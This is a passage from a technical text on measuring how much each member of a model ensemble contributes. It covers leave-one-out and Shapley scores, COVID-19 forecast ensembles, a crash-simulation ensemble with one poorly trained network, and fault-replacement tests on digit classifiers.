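| 10.1 | 10.98 | 0.95 | +0.31 |
| 9.8 | 11.05 | 1.10 | +0.46 |
| 14 | 10.00 | 0.00 | −0.64 |

The bad member stands out because removing it brings the mean to exactly 10. Removing any good member makes the error worse, since the bad member's output of 14 then gets a quarter of the weight instead of a fifth. The good members look important largely because the bad one is still there. If the analyst discards the bad member and repeats the analysis on the other four, their scores drop to between 0.001 and 0.004.

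The good members' scores also don't reflect their accuracy. The outputs 9.8 and 10.2 are equally accurate, yet 9.8 scores 0.46 and 10.2 only 0.26, because 9.8 is further from the inflated mean and lowers it more. The COVID-19 study by Kim and colleagues includes a simulation of the same effect. Two forecasters are too low by 1 and by 0.5, and a third is too high by an amount b. Once b exceeds 2, the forecaster that is too low by 1 becomes the most important, although it is less accurate than the one that is too low by 0.5. At b = 3, the formula gives them scores of 1.31 and 0.75. Even the third forecaster, by far the least accurate, scores 0.31, because without it both remaining forecasts would be too low. A member's score therefore describes its contribution to this particular ensemble, and a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the member is useless.

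The scores also depend on the combination rule. The median of the five outputs is 10.1. Removing either 14 or 10.2 lowers it to 10.0, so both members get a score of −0.01. The median doesn't change when a high output moves even higher, so leave-one-out scores under the median don't distinguish a wildly wrong member from one that is slightly too high. An analyst who wants to find the bad member should also calculate scores under the mean, even if the ensemble uses the median.

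### Why an average's error cannot exceed the average error

Each member's output is missing from exactly one of the M reduced ensembles, so the average of the reduced means equals the full mean. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) uses this identity to prove that removing a random member cannot reduce the loss on average if the loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Squared error, absolute error and cross-entropy (the usual training loss for classifiers) are all convex.

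For squared error, the average score exactly equals the members' variance around their mean, divided by (M − 1)². This is because the shifts s_j add up to zero, so the terms containing e cancel and only the average of s_j² remains. In the example, the average score is 2.58/16, or 0.16. Without the bad member, it is 0.025/9, or about 0.003. One outlier thus inflates the ensemble's average score, so a table full of positive scores doesn't prove that the ensemble has no bad member.

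Convexity also explains why the loss of an averaged prediction can't exceed the average of the members' losses. If one member is too high by 3 and another is too low by 1, their errors partly cancel. Their average prediction is too high by 1, while the average size of their errors is 2. If both are too high, by 3 and by 1, nothing cancels, so the average prediction is off by 2, which is also the average size of their errors.

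Krogh and Vedelsby showed in 1994 that the squared error of the mean equals the members' average squared error minus their variance around the mean. In the five-number example, 0.64 = 3.22 − 2.58. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) warns that people often wrongly cite this result as the reason all ensembles work. The result covers squared error and the ordinary average, and it compares the ensemble with its average member, not its best. Each of the four good members in the example has a squared error of 0.04 or less, far below the ensemble's 0.64.

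Accuracy isn't convex, so neither guarantee applies to it. Suppose there are two classes, and five members give the correct one probabilities of 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.85. The average is 0.49, so the ensemble is wrong. Removing any one of the first four raises the average to 0.51 and corrects the answer. Those four members have negative scores, and the fifth scores zero because the ensemble is still wrong without it, so removing a member helps on average.

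Mattei and Garreau found a similar contrast when they classified pictures of skin lesions as melanoma or a benign growth. As they added members to the ensemble, cross-entropy fell steadily, but accuracy showed no clear trend. Accuracy rose on pictures that a very large ensemble would get right and fell on those it would get wrong. Slightly negative accuracy scores across most of a table don't by themselves point to a bad member or a calculation error.

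### A crash-simulation ensemble with one bad network

Chavare used 85 simulations to train his ten networks and five to test them. The simulations differed only in the thicknesses of the bumper beam's two welded parts. Each network predicts the movement of every point on the beam at 101 time steps. Chavare focuses mainly on one point on the front face, which moves back by roughly 175 to 185 mm at its peak.

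The test errors of 2.45% to 2.50% for nine networks and 6.69% for the one with seed 3 are relative errors, meaning the size of the difference between prediction and simulation as a share of the size of the true movement. Chavare gives the ensemble's error as 2.89%, or about 2.47% without seed 3. Both figures are averages of the members' own errors. The ten listed errors add up to 28.91%, and a tenth of that is 2.89%. The study doesn't report the error of the averaged prediction. That error can't be larger than 2.89%, because relative error is convex too, but it could be much smaller if seed 3 erred in a different direction from the rest.

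Without seed 3, the average of the members' individual errors drops from 2.89% to 2.47%, because removing an above-average number from a list always lowers the list's average. This drop isn't a leave-one-out score, which would measure the change in the error of the averaged prediction. Whether that prediction improves without seed 3 depends on the direction of seed 3's errors, and the published figures aren't enough to tell.

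They do show how seed 3 affects the ensemble's estimate of its own uncertainty. At each time step, Chavare computes the standard deviation σ of the ten predictions and draws a band extending 2σ either side of their mean. If the spread of the networks' predictions accurately reflected their error, and the errors were normally distributed, the true movement would lie inside this band about 95% of the time.

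Suppose nine members agree exactly and the tenth differs from them by d. The tenth member moves the mean by 0.1d. Nine members are then 0.1d from the mean and one is 0.9d from it, so the variance is (9 × 0.01d² + 0.81d²)/10 = 0.09d² and the standard deviation σ is 0.3d. The outlier therefore changes the standard deviation three times as much as it changes the mean. With M members, this ratio is √(M − 1), so it grows with the size of the ensemble. The full band is 4σ wide, or 1.2d, and would have zero width without the outlier. It extends 0.7d from the nine towards the outlier and 0.5d in the other direction, so the outlier lies outside it.

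The same arithmetic gives two figures that Chavare doesn't list. If the other nine seeds agree closely, dividing the band's width by 1.2 gives seed 3's distance from them. He also reports the mean and standard deviation of the ten errors on each test run. If nine errors are equal and the tenth is larger by D, their standard deviation is 0.3D. The seed 3 errors calculated this way average 6.7%, which matches the reported 6.69%, so the assumption of nine equal errors fits well.

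| Test run | Average error of the ten | Seed 3's error (calculated) | Mean band width | Seed 3's distance from the rest (calculated) | Time steps with the true value in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.37% | 4.5% | 2.43 mm | 2.0 mm | 5% |
| 37 | 2.50% | 5.1% | 3.67 mm | 3.1 mm | 6% |
| 5 | 2.97% | 7.8% | 11.06 mm | 9.2 mm | 67% |
| 33 | 3.06% | 8.0% | 11.09 mm | 9.2 mm | 67% |
| 83 | 3.56% | 8.1% | 10.01 mm | 8.3 mm | 65% |

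On runs 5, 33 and 83, seed 3, the bad network, moves the ensemble's average prediction by less than 1 mm, so it would be hard to notice from the average alone, but it accounts for nearly all of a band 10 to 11 mm wide. On runs 16 and 37, seed 3 lies closer to the others and the bands shrink to 2.4 and 3.7 mm. These bands miss the true movement at about 19 of every 20 time steps because the nine good networks share a bias, which their agreement hides. Average coverage over the five runs was 42.2%. Removing seed 3 would narrow the bands further and would probably reduce coverage.

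For comparison, Chavare trained a single network of the same design with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and ran it 50 times per test case. Its bands averaged 13.75 mm and contained the true movement at every time step, but its average error was 4.50%, compared with 2.89% for the ensemble. The ensemble's figure is an upper limit on the error of its averaged prediction, so its advantage in accuracy may be larger than these figures indicate.

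Chavare kept seed 3 partly because he thinks an ensemble is meant to capture disagreement between a bad run and the others. The bands were widest on the three runs where the nine good networks also made their largest errors, so the disagreement did give some information about difficulty. But he also interprets disagreement among members as a sign of what the training data leave open, and that doesn't describe seed 3 well. Its best training loss was 0.042, against about 0.023 for the others, so it fitted even the data it had seen much less closely. Its distance from the rest reflects failed training at least as much as real doubt about the beam. Ten other seeds without a bad run would have produced much narrower bands for the same five crashes.

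Five test runs are too few to establish whether removing seed 3 improves the prediction. Neighbouring time steps of one crash are closely related, so a bootstrap has to resample whole runs instead of the 505 individual steps. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) similarly resamples scientific papers instead of pairs of papers, because treating the pairs as independent would overstate the precision. With so few runs, an exact test is also possible. If removing seed 3 made no systematic difference, each run's change in error would be as likely to be positive as negative. The sign-flip test in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, goes through every pattern of signs when there are at most 12 items. Five runs have 2⁵ = 32 patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The result would therefore miss the usual 5% threshold even if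 removing seed 3 improved the prediction on all five runs.

Chavare gives 2.6 mm as the upper limit for the thickness of one of the two parts, but lists 2.62, 2.77 and 2.79 mm for the three test runs with wide bands. Either the stated limit is wrong, or those three beams lie outside the range he meant to cover, where a poorly trained network would probably do worst. The study also can't show how often bad runs occur, because one in ten is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere between 0.3% and 45%.

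## Reading a member's leave-one-out score

A member's leave-one-out score depends on the other members' errors as well as its own, so an accurate network can score close to zero and a bad one can score highest. An analyst needs to know what produced a score before acting on it.

### What goes into the score

Kim and colleagues split the score into parts for an ensemble that averages its outputs, with negative squared error as the measure of performance. Let eᵢ be member i's error, meaning its prediction minus the true value, and let R be the sum of the other members' errors. The full ensemble's error is (eᵢ + R)/M, and without member i it is R/(M − 1). The score is the difference between the two squared errors:

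scoreᵢ = R²/(M − 1)² − (eᵢ + R)²/M².

Multiplying out the second square gives

scoreᵢ = −eᵢ²/M² − 2eᵢR/M² + (2M − 1)R²/[M(M − 1)]².

The first term penalizes the member's own error. The second is positive when that error has the opposite sign to the others' total error, so the two partly cancel. The third grows with the size of the others' total error, which is large when their errors are large and have the same sign. A member therefore scores higher when it is accurate, when its error offsets the others', and when the others make similar errors.

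The five predictions from the previous section (10.2, 9.9, 10.1, 9.8 and 14, with a true value of 10) show how unequal these parts can be.

| Output | Own error | Offset | Others' total error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | −0.002 | +0.067 | +0.397 | +0.46 |
| 10.2 | −0.002 | −0.061 | +0.325 | +0.26 |
| 14 | −0.640 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.64 |

The members that output 9.8 and 10.2 get the same tiny penalty for their own errors. Most of each one's score comes from the last term, which is large only because the other members include the bad one.

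The formula also shows that a very inaccurate member can still help. If the other members' average error is r, adding a member reduces the ensemble's squared error whenever the new member's error is between r and −(2M − 1)r. In an ensemble of ten, a member's error can be up to 19 times the others' average error, as long as it has the opposite sign. The ideal error is −9r, which brings the ensemble's error to zero and gives the member a score of r². A tenth member with no error would score only 0.19r².

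Over many inputs such offsets tend to average out, unless the members have lasting biases. Suppose all M members are equally accurate, and their errors have mean zero, variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ. The expected score is then σ²(1 − ρ)/[M(M − 1)]. For ten members and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.0056σ², about 1% of the ensemble's squared error of 0.55σ². Low scores are thus normal in a large ensemble of similar networks. The ten scores add up to 0.056σ², only about an eighth of the 0.45σ² reduction in error from using ten members instead of one.

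### The least accurate model in Massachusetts

Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in Massachusetts illustrate the offset. On 27 November 2021, teams predicted the number of deaths in the week ending 25 December. Kim and colleagues score such forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), which compares each of a forecast's 23 quantiles with the outcome. The penalty for a quantile at level τ is 2τ for each death below the outcome, or 2(1 − τ) for each death above it, and the WIS is the average penalty. A lower WIS is better. For the median, the penalty equals the size of the error.

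The model CovidAnalytics-DELPHI had a WIS of 123.4, compared with 20.4 for Karlen-pypm and 38.5 for UMass-MechBayes. It was the least accurate of the nine models in the comparison but also the most important. The other eight predicted too few deaths, most by a small amount, while DELPHI predicted too many. The ensemble's median fell below 150 deaths, further from the true number, only when DELPHI was removed. Karlen-pypm was much more accurate, but several other models made similar forecasts, so removing it hurt the ensemble less.

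That example covers only one week, and over all of 2021 the more accurate models tended to have higher scores. A model that always predicts too high helps only when the others predict too low, so a high score in one week is a weak reason to keep it.

These forecasting models aren't all neural networks, but the formula uses only the members' outputs and the true value, so it applies to any ensemble that takes a mean. The sizes of the terms differ, because copies of one network usually share more of their errors than models from separate research teams do. This lowers the scores of ordinary members and raises the score of any member that errs in the opposite direction.

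In the previous section's simulation, two forecasters are too low by 1 and by 0.5. Kim and colleagues repeated it with forecasts that give a full probability distribution and found much the same pattern. When the third forecaster was also too low, the least biased of the three was the most important, but a small upward bias made the third the most important. If the third is too high by 1.5, the three biases cancel. For single-number forecasts, the formula then gives it a score of 0.56, against 0.25 and 0.06 for the other two, although it is the least accurate.

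Another simulation varied the forecasters' confidence. All three had the right average, but two were overconfident, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7 where the correct value was 1. The ensemble's standard deviation was the average of the three, so it was correct when the third forecaster had a standard deviation of 1.8. The third forecaster was the most important when its standard deviation was between 0.7 and about 2.4, even though its forecasts were far too vague at the upper end. Above that range, the most overconfident forecaster became the most important because it narrowed the ensemble's forecast. The badly trained network in Chavare's crash ensemble might likewise get a positive score under a measure that takes the uncertainty band into account, since the bands were too narrow even with that network included.

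### Members that hide each other

Leave-one-out analysis can miss a loss that appears only when two members are removed together. Suppose an ensemble has five classifiers that all recognise the digits 1 to 9, but only A and B, which are identical, have seen a 0 in training. For a picture of a 0, A and B each give the digit 0 a probability of 0.9 and the digit 6 a probability of 0.1. The other three each give 0 no probability, 6 a probability of 0.2, and every remaining digit 0.1.

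| Members combined | Average for 0 | Average for 6 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Without A | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Without A and B | 0.00 | 0.20 | 6 |

Removing either member A or member B alone changes no answers, so each has a leave-one-out score of exactly zero. Removing both makes the ensemble wrong on every picture of a 0. If a tenth of the test pictures are 0s, accuracy drops by 10 percentage points. The margin falls from 0.20 to 0.05 when either one is removed, which is some warning of this.

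*ModelLens* (2026), which describes a system for finding a suitable model for a task, reports the same effect among the system's inputs. A model's name and its written description carry overlapping information. Each contributed a good deal on its own, but leave-one-out scores obscured this because the other input was still present.

Leave-one-out scores can also fail to reveal two bad members whose errors cancel. Suppose the true value is 10, three good members predict 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1, and two bad ones predict 6 and 14. The mean is 10. Removing the member that predicts 14 lowers the mean to 9 and raises the squared error from 0 to 1, so that member scores +1.00. The member that predicts 6 also scores +1.00, while none of the good members scores more than 0.001. The two worst members therefore look like the only ones worth keeping, yet removing both leaves the mean at 10 and the error at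 0. The ensemble is accurate as long as both bad members run and their errors keep cancelling, but if one goes offline, the ensemble's prediction is off by 1.

Removing members in pairs exposes both problems. Five members form 10 pairs and ten members form 45, so testing every pair takes little work once the analyst has saved the outputs. Members in groups of three or more can also mask one another's influence, so pairs aren't a complete check.

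Some members, by contrast, are useful only together. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a summarising model combines the answers of two of four members with a clue of its own. The right answer is 1 when an odd number of three bits are 1. The summariser has one of the bits, and two of the members have one each of the others. Each of these two members alone is no better than a guess, and they rarely disagree, so a search for accurate or varied members would reject them. With both, the summariser is right every time, whereas no other pair gets it above 90%. If the ensemble contains just those two, removing either one destroys the benefit, so leave-one-out scores credit the full benefit to each of them, whereas they credit neither of two duplicates with the benefit they both provide.

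### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game, deals with both cases. Members join the ensemble one at a time in random order. Each gets credit for the change in performance when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders. In symbols,

φᵢ = Σ_S |S|! (M − |S| − 1)!/M! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

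where S runs over all subsets of the other members, |S| is the number of members in S, and v(S) is the performance of an ensemble made of S alone.

To calculate it by hand, keep only A, B and one of the networks that never saw a 0, called C. Any group that contains A or B gets every picture right, and C alone gets 90% right. All three leave-one-out scores are zero. A can join three different groups:

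| Members already present | Accuracy before A joins | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| C | 90% | 100% | 10 |
| B and C | 100% | 100% | 0 |

In a third of the orders, though, A joins first, and its gain is the difference between its accuracy and that of an ensemble with no members, which makes no prediction. Kim and colleagues argue that a scoring rule can't apply to a missing prediction and that any number assigned to it would be meaningless, so they leave the empty set out. The analyst then averages the gains for each subset size and averages those results over the sizes. This gives a subset of s members a weight of 1/[(M − 1) × C(M − 1, s)], where C(M − 1, s) is the number of subsets of that size. A's average gain is 5 points for subsets of one member and 0 for the subset of two, so its value is 2.5 points. B's value is also 2.5, and C's is 0.

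*Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) keeps the empty set and gives it either the score of a guess or zero. With zero, A and B get 35 points each and C gets 30, which add up to the ensemble's accuracy of 100%. C gets 30 points because it would be right on 90% of pictures alone. Without the empty set, C gets nothing because adding it never improves a group that already has a member. Leaving out the empty set is more useful for deciding whether a member belongs in an ensemble, though Kim and colleagues, who leave it out, concede that their values only approximate Shapley values. Their values add up to M/(M − 1) times the gain of the full ensemble over its average member. In the earlier case of ten equally accurate members, each gets 0.05σ², nine times its leave-one-out score.

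Evaluating every non-empty subset of ten members requires 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 ensembles, whereas leave-one-out analysis requires 11. If the networks' saved outputs only need averaging, 1,023 is still a small number. But twenty members form more than a million subsets, and systems in which language models exchange text have to run again for each one.

Feng and colleagues therefore use the leave-one-out score as a stand-in for the Shapley value. The score is one term in the Shapley sum, with weight 1/M, and they found that the two measures correlate. They interpret a positive score as a contribution, a score near zero as redundancy and a negative score as harm. Redundancy can depend on the other members, though. In the digit example, A is redundant only while B is in the ensemble.

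### Ten forecasting models compared

Kim and colleagues calculated both measures for ten of the 56 individual models that sent COVID-19 death forecasts to the US hub. Each of the ten had supplied more than 90% of the possible forecasts for 50 states, four horizons and 109 weeks from November 2020. In their main analysis, a model with a missing forecast got the worst score for that task. The table also gives the leave-one-out scores from an alternative analysis that skips missing forecasts.

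| Model | Average WIS | Leave-one-out score | The same, gaps skipped | All-subsets score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPagano-RtDriven | 40.2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.81 |
| Karlen-pypm | 41.2 | 0.92 | 1.54 | 3.11 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 42.8 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 1.87 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 45.8 | −0.21 | 0.10 | 1.06 |
| CU-select | 47.3 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 1.64 |
| RobertWalraven-ESG | 49.8 | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 51.7 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 1.23 |
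| COVIDhub-baseline | 52.1 | −0.62 | −0.62 | 0.10 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 52.6 | −0.70 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| PSI-DRAFT | 71.7 | −1.00 | −0.31 | −1.94 |

More accurate models are mostly more important here, with exceptions such as USC-SI_kJalpha, which is less accurate than MOBS-GLEAM_COVID but more important by either measure. The two measures of importance also rank the models similarly. They agree less on sign, since three models with positive all-subsets scores have negative leave-one-out scores in the main analysis. Kim and colleagues explain that a model has more trouble adding value when all the others are already present. They state that every model's leave-one-out score is lower than its all-subsets score, but PSI-DRAFT's is not. A poor model probably does more damage in small ensembles, since it has half the weight in an ensemble of two and only a tenth in the full ensemble.

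The treatment of missing forecasts matters at least as much. The ten leave-one-out scores in the main analysis average −0.04. With complete data, the average couldn't be negative, because the WIS is convex and removing a random member from a mean can't improve a convex score on average. The negative average must therefore come from the penalties for missing forecasts. When missing forecasts are skipped instead, the average rises to +0.25, and two models, MOBS-GLEAM_COVID and RobertWalraven-ESG, change from harmful to helpful. Dropping them for their negative scores would have meant dropping them for late or missing submissions.

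The all-subsets score gives the gain from adding a model to a small group as much weight as the gain from adding it to a large one, although in the Massachusetts data the small-group gains varied widely, particularly in weeks when some models were much worse than others. Leave-one-out scores stayed fairly stable when one or two other models were missing. They also describe the ensemble in use, so they better indicate what would happen if a member failed. The all-subsets score is better for dividing credit among members, or for judging whether a member would still be useful in a different ensemble.

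### The modelimportance package

The R package *modelimportance*, by Kim and colleagues, calculates both scores. It evaluates means by squared error, medians by absolute error, quantiles by WIS, and probabilities for a set of categories by log score, the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. By default, it sets any log score below −10 to −10, so that a probability of zero doesn't produce an infinite penalty. The user can combine forecasts by mean, by median or by averaging whole distributions. The package drops missing forecasts by default, but can instead give them the worst or the average score.

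The package calculates leave-one-out scores by default. If the user asks for all subsets instead, it gives each subset the same weight unless the user chooses Shapley weighting, an option called "perm_based". With ten members, each member can join 511 non-empty subsets of the others. The subset that contains all nine others has a weight of 1/511 under equal weighting and 1/9 under Shapley weighting. Subsets of four or five members account for 49% of the equally weighted score, but only 22% of the Shapley version. The package's guidance is to use equal weights when the user is equally interested in every subset size. This appears to be backwards, since the Shapley weights are the ones that treat every size equally.

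With three members, the choice between equal and Shapley weights hardly matters. In the flu example from the previous section, the three models score 47.4, 24.3 and −79.8 with equal weights and 44.8, 25.3 and −78.6 with Shapley weights. Running time is a bigger concern. With ten models and 100 tasks, the all-subsets calculation took up to about 1,110 seconds. With more than 12 models, it took over 20 minutes for five tasks, even with four processes in parallel. Much of this time must be software overhead, because computing the averages takes very little time.

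### A thousand small neural networks

Larger ensembles need an approximation, which usually means drawing random joining orders and averaging the gains. In *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games*, Rozemberczki and Sarkar (2021) propose Troupe, a slower but more precise method for classifiers with two classes. They tested it on nine simple classifiers, few enough for an exact calculation. On data from the streaming site Twitch, the average error was 9.7% with 100 random orders, 3.1% with 1,000 random orders, and 1.4% with Troupe.

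Rozemberczki and Sarkar define the score differently. For each input, a member contributes the probability it gives to the right class, divided by the number of members in the full ensemble. A group of members succeeds if its total contribution reaches a threshold, and a member's value is the chance that it brings the total up to the threshold when members join in random order. Since no contribution is below zero, no member can have a negative value, however bad it is. They therefore calculate a second value from the inputs the ensemble gets wrong, which measures how much each member contributed to the mistake.

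They then applied the method to 1,000 neural networks, each with a single hidden layer of 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 units and 20 randomly chosen input features. The task was to sort networks of Reddit users into two classes. Larger networks had higher values for both correct and incorrect decisions, probably because they give more extreme probabilities, which carry more weight whether they are right or wrong. A high value indicates influence, but someone who looked only at the correct decisions would mistake it for quality.

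In another test, Rozemberczki and Sarkar mixed random noise into the outputs of 10 of 20 decision trees. Even slight noise clearly lowered the noisy trees' average value. The researchers conclude that the method can identify adversarial models, but random noise is easy to detect. An attacker's network that behaves normally on the scoring data would keep its normal value.

### When to drop, keep or investigate a member

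A clearly negative score is a reason to look for a cause. The analyst can check whether a few inputs or missing outputs produce it, and then examine the member's training record and its accuracy on each class. In Chavare's crash ensemble, the suspect network's best training loss was nearly twice that of the others. The high loss is a better reason to retrain or drop the network than any score from five test runs, because it doesn't depend on how the network's errors combined with those of the other members. If the analyst finds no cause, the member should stay until its score is negative on new data too.

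A score near zero doesn't justify removing a member when the aim is to survive failures. If an operator drops B, which duplicates A, from the three-member digit ensemble because its score is zero, accuracy stays at 100%, but A's score rises from 0 to 10 points because the ensemble now depends on A alone for every picture of a 0. Dropping B makes sense only if running it costs more than the protection is worth, or if the operator has a better replacement, such as a network chosen using a verification score.

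A high score for an inaccurate member should also be investigated. The member may be offsetting a bias that all the others share, as in Massachusetts, and correcting that bias would be safer than relying on one bad member to cancel it. The member may also be half of a pair like the networks that predicted 6 and 14. Removing members two at a time would reveal such a pair.

Accuracy alone cannot replace these checks. Feng and colleagues tested 12 methods of combining language models on 12 data sets, using five pools of three to eight models. They grouped the methods into three families, giving 15 combinations of pool and family. A model's accuracy alone had no significant correlation with its leave-one-out score in 12 of these combinations, and the correlation was at most 0.29 in the other three. These results probably understate the link, because each correlation pools results from different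 data sets, so differences between tasks can obscure differences between models, and because small leave-one-out scores contain a lot of random error. The link was much closer for the COVID-19 models, which varied widely in accuracy and were combined in a plain average.

Random error is also why selecting members requires data that wasn't used to score them. Suppose ten members are equally good and dropping any one would make no difference, but each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The lowest of the ten scores will be about −0.15 on average. Dropping that member appears to gain 0.15 points on the same data, but there is no gain on new data.

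Rozemberczki and Sarkar avoid this by training a forest of 50 trees on 40% of their data, scoring the trees on another 30% and testing the selected groups on the last 30%. Zhang and colleagues similarly choose members using questions with known answers and measure accuracy on the rest. Even with a separate test set, the selection can be poor. Rozemberczki and Sarkar add trees in order of score, and identical members have identical Shapley values, so they would add two copies of a good tree one after the other. An analyst who removes several members should recalculate the scores after each removal, and use the final test set only after choosing the final members.

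## Replacing a member with a faulty one as a test

Leave-one-out analysis simulates removing a member, but many faulty members stay in the ensemble, and the combination rule still uses their outputs. In those cases, a removal test understates the harm because it measures the loss of the member's good output but not the effect of its bad one. For the same reason, guaranteeing safety against replacement requires twice the margin needed for removal.

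In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2024) simulated a self-driving car that follows another vehicle and uses neural networks to detect it. With two networks, the car acts on a detection only when both agree. The researchers damaged some networks by overwriting weights in a random layer with random values between −100 and 300. When one network of a pair was damaged, the car crashed in six or seven of ten runs, depending on the pair. With a single sound network, which is what remains after removing the damaged one, it never crashed in ten runs. When the damaged network disagreed with the sound one, the car didn't adjust its speed, so it tended to run into the vehicle in front.

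The difference between the effects of removing and replacing a member isn't always this large. In the five-member vote described earlier, a member that guessed at random did no more harm than a missing one. So the result of a replacement test depends heavily on which fault the analyst chooses.

### How to run the test

The analyst starts with a list of faults that could plausibly occur. Some can be simulated by editing a member's saved probabilities. For a member stuck on one class, the analyst overwrites them with 1 for that class and 0 for the others. Five members and ten classes give 50 such cases, which a computer can work through in seconds. Giving a member full confidence in the strongest rival class on every input simulates the worst case. Other faults take more work, such as training a member on data with a gap, or changing a network's weights and running it again to simulate damaged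 memory. It's best to include faults of different severity, since a mild one may show only that the ensemble survives mild faults.

An analyst testing an ensemble already in use replaces each member in turn with a faulty network, because some members determine the result in more close cases than others. To test a method of building ensembles, the analyst draws many ensembles from a pool of trained networks and replaces one member in each. The analyst needs several faulty networks for each type of fault, since any one of them may be unusually harmless.

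Ensembles drawn from the same pool share members, so 100 of them provide less evidence than 100 ensembles trained separately. With 17 networks in the pool and five in each ensemble, each network appears in about 29 of the 100. A bootstrap should therefore resample networks instead of ensembles.

The test also needs a control, in which another non-faulty network replaces the member. Even this swap changes some predictions, because separately trained networks disagree on some inputs. The effect of the fault is the difference between the ensemble's results with the faulty network and its results with the control network.

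The analyst then compares each ensemble's accuracy, switch rate and margin before and after the replacement, using the same inputs. The analyst also counts how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. If the fault affects only a few classes, accuracy on those classes should be measured separately, because a fall of 20 percentage points on one of ten equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only two points.

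### Digit classifiers with three digits missing

Kovács and colleagues ran such a test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used five network designs: a linear classifier with no hidden layer, two networks with a single hidden layer of 32 or 64 units, and two small convolutional networks, which scan the picture with 16 or 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels. For each design, they trained 17 sound networks and drew 100 random ensembles of five from them.

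They also trained 28 faulty networks per design, seven for each of four sets of missing digits: 0 to 2, 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and 3 to 5. In each of the 100 ensembles, they replaced the first member with a faulty network of the same design, once for each set of missing digits. The table gives the range over the four sets.

| Design | Accuracy with five sound members | Change with one faulty member (points) | Switch rate | Margin with five sound members | Fall in margin |
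|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 92.57% | −0.16 to −0.11 | 0.96–1.21% | 0.844 | 0.079–0.099 |
| 32 hidden units | 96.50% | −0.08 to +0.15 | 0.55–0.65% | 0.932 | 0.096–0.109 |
| 64 hidden units | 97.43% | −0.08 to +0.06 | 0.31–0.42% | 0.954 | 0.101–0.112 |
| 32 filters | 98.15% | +0.01 to +0.07 | 0.26–0.31% | 0.977 | 0.106–0.116 |
| 16 filters | 98.23% | 0.00 to +0.11 | 0.30–0.33% | 0.968 | 0.102–0.114 |

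The largest loss of accuracy was 0.16 points, in ensembles of linear classifiers with one member trained without any 1s, 2s or 3s. Kovács and colleagues conclude that the ensembles degrade gracefully, meaning that the failure of one member typically lowers accuracy by less than 1%. That standard is lenient for networks this accurate, because the ensembles with 16 filters misclassify 1.77% of pictures, and losing a full point would increase their errors by more than half.

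### Why four confident members still win

The margin falls by about as much as arithmetic predicts. Suppose all five sound members are certain of the right digit, and one is replaced by a faulty member that is certain of a wrong digit on pictures of the missing digits and certain of the right digit on the rest. The margin then falls by 2/5 on pictures of the missing digits, which is the most that replacing one of five members can lower it, and stays the same on the others. Since the three missing digits make up about 30% of the pictures, the average margin should fall by about 0.3 × 2/5 = 0.12.

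The digits aren't equally common in the MNIST test set, so the prediction differs slightly between the four sets. The ensembles with 32 filters are the best ones to compare because their non-faulty members are the most confident.

| Missing digits | Share of test pictures | Predicted fall in margin | Measured fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 31.5% | 0.126 | 0.115 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 31.8% | 0.127 | 0.116 |
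| 2, 3, 4 | 30.2% | 0.121 | 0.113 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 28.8% | 0.115 | 0.106 |

The measured falls follow the same order as the shares but are 7 to 9% smaller than predicted, probably because the faulty member gives its top wrong digit a probability below 1. If that probability is q for a given picture, the margin on the picture falls by (1 + q)/5. The measured falls imply that q averages 0.83 to 0.86, so a network that has never seen a 0 usually puts most of its probability on one of the digits it knows rather than spreading it evenly among them.

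The ensemble still gives the right answer on most of these pictures because a single member can add at most 1 to a wrong digit's total. If the four sound members score the right digit higher than that wrong digit by an average of g, their combined lead is 4g. This lead is more than the faulty member can overcome whenever g is above 0.25, and on most MNIST pictures g is close to 1. The faulty member can change the answer only on pictures where the other four give the right digit a small lead or get the answer wrong.

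### How hard the digit test was

The test was easy to pass because the fault was mild. A network trained without three of the ten digits can still classify most pictures of the other seven. A member that was confidently wrong on every picture could lower the margin by up to 0.4, more than three times as much as these faults did.

The easy task mattered more, at least for the convolutional networks. With five members, a margin above 0.4 protects a prediction from any fault in one of them. The average margin is usually a poor guide to how many inputs fall below such a threshold, but very few can when the average is close to 1. For the ensembles with 32 filters, the average margin is 0.023 below 1. Each picture with a margin of 0.4 or less is at least 0.6 below 1, so at most 0.023/0.6, or 3.8%, of pictures can have such a margin. A fault in one member, however severe, could therefore have changed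 at most 3.8% of predictions. The same calculation gives 26% for the linear classifiers, so a more severe fault might have harmed them considerably.

Accuracy also shows only part of what changed. When one linear classifier was trained without any 0s, 1s or 2s, the ensemble's prediction changed on 0.96% of pictures, while accuracy fell by only 0.14 points. The test set has 10,000 pictures, so an average of 96 predictions changed for a net loss of 14 right answers. At one extreme, the published figures could mean that 55 pictures went from right to wrong and 41 from wrong to right. At the other, they could mean that 14 went from right to wrong and 82 from one wrong digit to another.

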